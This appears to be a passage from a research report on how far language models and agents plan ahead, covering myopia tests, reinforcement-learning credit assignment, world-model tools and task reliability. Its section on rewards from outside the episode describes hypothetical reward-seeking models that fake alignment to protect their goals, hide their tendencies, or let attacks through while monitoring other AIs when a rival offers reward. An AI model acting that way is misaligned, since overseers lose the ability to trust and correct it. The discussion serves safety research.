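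*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* looked for long-range plans in models that write out their reasoning before answering, by testing how much information their hidden states contain about later reasoning. The hidden states mostly supported the next small step and showed little sign of an overall plan, a pattern the paper calls a "myopic horizon".

The whole system can still follow a long plan, even if no single hidden state represents it, because the model can write the plan in its reasoning and read it back at each later step. Inferring a short planning horizon from the hidden states alone would be like calling TD-MPC2 myopic because it searches only three steps ahead.

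### A test of steering, and what it measured

In *Steering Behaviour* (2022), Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment tried to test for myopia using only models' outputs. They prompted models to choose at random between two answers labelled A and B, one friendly and one full of insults and false claims, and compared the probabilities of the two labels. The labels themselves are harmless, so they reasoned that a model would give the toxic answer's label a lower probability only if its prediction accounted for the text it would have to write next.

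Four base GPT-3 models showed almost no preference between the labels of a friendly answer and a toxic one across 1,088 prompts. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, favoured the friendly answer's label. This preference nearly disappeared when both answers were toxic or both were friendly. The prompts reused about 32 pairs of answers in about 25 templates, so they amount to far fewer than 1,088 independent tests.

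Murphy and Kinniment later realized that a myopic model could behave the same way, because it might give a label a low probability simply because the label appears next to toxic text in the prompt. They proposed comparing prompts that call for only the label with prompts that call for repeating the whole answer. Stronger steering in the second case would suggest that the model takes later tokens into account.

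Commenters questioned whether even this would measure myopia. One pointed out that an ordinary next-token predictor would steer too if its prompt described an AI that never says anything offensive. Another argued that GPT-3 must look ahead to choose between "a" and "an". Given a description of a fierce orange predator from India, it gave "a" the higher probability, as "a tiger" requires. For a clever orange ape from Indonesia, the probabilities were split about 55 to 45, which the commenter attributed to people writing both "a orangutan" and "an orangutan".

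One of the two researchers replied that this kind of looking ahead still helps predict the next token. The safety question is whether a model would accept a worse prediction now to make better ones later. Predicting "orangutan" to get "an" right does not involve that trade, so it counts as myopic. The label test cannot answer the question because it does not show that the model made its current prediction worse.

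OpenAI had trained most of these InstructGPT models by imitation, without reinforcement learning in the usual sense, on human demonstrations and on the model outputs that human labellers rated highest. But choosing examples by the quality of the whole answer has an effect similar to that of reinforcement learning, because an opening that tends to lead to a bad ending appears less often in the data.

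### Reinforcement learning on whole tasks

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning can train a model on the later effects of its output, because the model reads what it has written. If a note like the extra digits in 55.0000000000034 helps the model finish the task, training will reinforce the habit of writing it.

In one common training method, a model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is compared with the average. Suppose four attempts at a programming task score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so training makes every token of the two successful attempts more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely. The method doesn't discount rewards, so the first token gets the same credit as the last, even if thousands of tokens and many tool calls lie between them.

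| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning on whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What training scores | The next token of existing text | The result of the task |
| Can a later score change earlier computation? | Yes, within the text the model can read | Yes |
| Can a later score reinforce earlier output? | No | Yes, until the episode ends |

If a task takes a week, training pushes the model to consider outcomes up to a week away. Training does not determine the model's preferences about later outcomes, as in Carlsmith's example of the gold coins.

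In a task with a thousand steps, a single score at the end gives little information about which steps were good. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents and long tasks, found that researchers respond by scoring individual steps. These scores do not necessarily shorten the horizon. If training still credits an action with the scores of all later steps, the agent gains by setting up high scores later, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Only a method like MONA, which credits each action with its own score alone, removes that incentive.

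### Rewards from outside the episode

A model trained on whole tasks might come to value reward itself. If it wants only the reward that reinforces its current actions, its planning horizon should end with the episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) considers whether the model might instead want reward for every model that shares its weights. Pretraining text often refers to an AI by its model name, as if all its copies were one individual, so a model could begin reinforcement learning already counting their reward as its own. Training would penalize this only if the model gave up reward in its own episode to help other copies. The post also considers it moderately likely that a model would protect the broader goal by scoring well so that training leaves the goal unchanged.

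In *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, asks whether someone other than the developers could supply the reward. A rival nation, for instance, might promise to retroactively reinforce actions that help it. It might also commit to running many copies of the model in simulated deployments where those actions earn reward.

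Limiting a model's objective to its current episode might not block either offer. Retroactive reward still reinforces the present action, however late it arrives. A model that cannot distinguish a real deployment from a simulated one also has to account for who might be scoring it. This resembles Xu and Hubinger's agent, which was unsure which step it was at and so acted to benefit later steps.

Developers control the rewards they give, but Mallen worries that they cannot stop others from making offers. A reward-seeker that responded to such offers might behave much like a deceptively aligned model. It could hide its real tendencies, or let attacks through when it was supposed to be monitoring other AI systems.

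One reason for doubt is that only local rewards shaped the model's reasoning in training. But distant actors can avoid competing with those rewards by asking for things that don't reduce them. Suppose a model values a distant promise of 10 points at only 0.01 points. It will refuse if complying would lose it 0.1 points of immediate reward, but it will comply if both choices earn the same immediate reward. Training on immediate reward cannot correct this, because the two choices score equally.

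A model with a shorter horizon than the episode might be safer. Mallen's post *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) describes models that seek the return on a single action instead of reward over the whole episode. Such models might be less likely to attempt a takeover and would usually be just as useful. However, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) warns that many models of this general kind would take little to satisfy, which makes them easy for an adversary to win over.

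All of this reasoning is about hypothetical models, and it matters only to the extent that real models seek reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to measure that tendency, since a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

### Agents that can call a world model

The agents so far in this section have no separate world model, although the theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that an agent must know how its environment works to succeed at sufficiently varied long goals. Developers can also give a language model a simulator as a tool. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families could use one well. At each turn, an agent could act or simulate an action first.

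The tests included four interactive tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The simulator for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. For questions about images, the agents could use a video-generating model to show what a change would look like.

Access to the perfect simulator lowered the average success rate of most models on the interactive tasks, with the GPT-5 models the exception. Some agents called the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused its predictions about 15% of the time. Performance fell by up to 5% when simulation was available or compulsory. Llama models used the simulator most but gained little, and larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones. Access made almost no difference on the image questions.

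Qian and colleagues trace most of the failures to agents asking for the wrong simulation, misreading the result, or failing to act on it consistently. The set-up may also have contributed. In the paper's procedure, each simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited turns. Each simulation also starts from the agent's real current state, so the agent cannot easily chain simulated steps into a long rollout.

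The result is weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026, because agents have improved greatly since GPT-5 came out in 2025 and only the strongest family tested avoided the drop. It does show that an accurate world model is not enough if the planner uses it badly.

*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds simulation into the agent's routine instead of leaving it as an optional tool. Its world model is a language model with a training horizon of one step. The model reads a description of the current state and an action, then writes a description of the next state. To choose an action, the agent picks a number of steps K, runs the model forward K steps with its own proposed actions, and reads the predicted states. At K = 0 it acts without simulating.

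In the version that needs no extra training of the agent, the agent picks K by reasoning about the situation. In the trained version, a small added network picks K. To create its first training examples, Liu and colleagues took actions from expert demonstrations and chose the K that maximized

ln p(expert's action | state, K imagined steps) − λK

where λ is a penalty for each simulated step. Suppose the logarithm is −2.0 without simulation, −1.5 with one step, −0.9 with two and −0.85 with three. With λ = 0.1, the scores are −2.0, −1.6, −1.1 and −1.15, so the label is K = 2. The imagined steps in these examples follow the expert's own actions, so they may give away the answer and make simulation look more useful than it is. A later stage of reinforcement learning can correct this, because it rewards success in the real task and still charges for each simulated step.

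The table shows success rates when the agent is Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and WebShop consists of online shopping tasks.

| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (reasons and acts in turn, no training) | 17.1% | 15.3% |
| RAP (tree search with a language model as world model, no training) | 27.9% | 11.3% |
| Imagine-then-Plan, no training | 35.7% | 20.1% |
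| Imitation of experts | 67.9% | 51.6% |
| IWM (imitation plus learning to predict next states) | 82.8% | 56.2% |
| Imagine-then-Plan, trained | 85.1% | 60.2% |

Simulation helped the untrained agent considerably. Among the trained agents, the one that simulates beats IWM on ALFWorld by only about three tasks out of 140. IWM learns to predict the effects of its actions but does not simulate before acting, so most of the benefit of a world model may come from what the agent learns in training, as with Dreamer.

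AdaMVE shortens its rollouts where its model is inaccurate, and Liu and colleagues also shorten them where looking ahead would not change the decision. Their trained agent learns from the result of the whole task, so it can pursue a distant goal even when it looks zero steps ahead (K = 0).

### Reliability and the length of a task

Even an agent with a good plan has to carry it out. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 gives the length that the agent completes at even odds:

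n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

The formula has the same form as the earlier one for a 20-step plan that depends on correct predictions, but p now refers to execution instead of prediction. An agent that correctly predicts what a command will do can still make an execution error, such as mistyping the command, misreading the output, or forgetting a decision it made an hour before. An execution error changes the real state, so the agent has to notice the damage and repair it, whereas a world-model error occurs in a simulation and the agent can discard it by observing the real state and replanning.

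Agents that repair their mistakes can complete much longer tasks. If an agent is 99% reliable per step but catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand does lasting harm, and the task length it has even odds of completing rises from 69 steps to 693. Repair depends partly on the software around the model, which runs its tools, stores its notes and retries failed steps. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks with better software. They also stress that the number of steps in a task is separate from the amount of text the model can read at once, since an agent can work through a long task by summarizing as it goes.

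The simple formula does not describe recent agents well. For reliability this high, it makes the 50% length about 6.6 times the 90% length. In April 2026, a Redwood Research post predicted that by the end of the year, AI would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people years or decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. For 90% reliability, the post predicted a task length of hours or days. A gap that wide suggests that agents repair most ordinary mistakes, and that many of the remaining failures come from obstacles in particular tasks that they cannot get past.

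The length of task an agent can complete is also a poor guide to its planning horizon. An agent that fails half of its 69-step tasks may still choose every step for its effect on the final result. Raising its per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% would let it complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, without any change in its goals.
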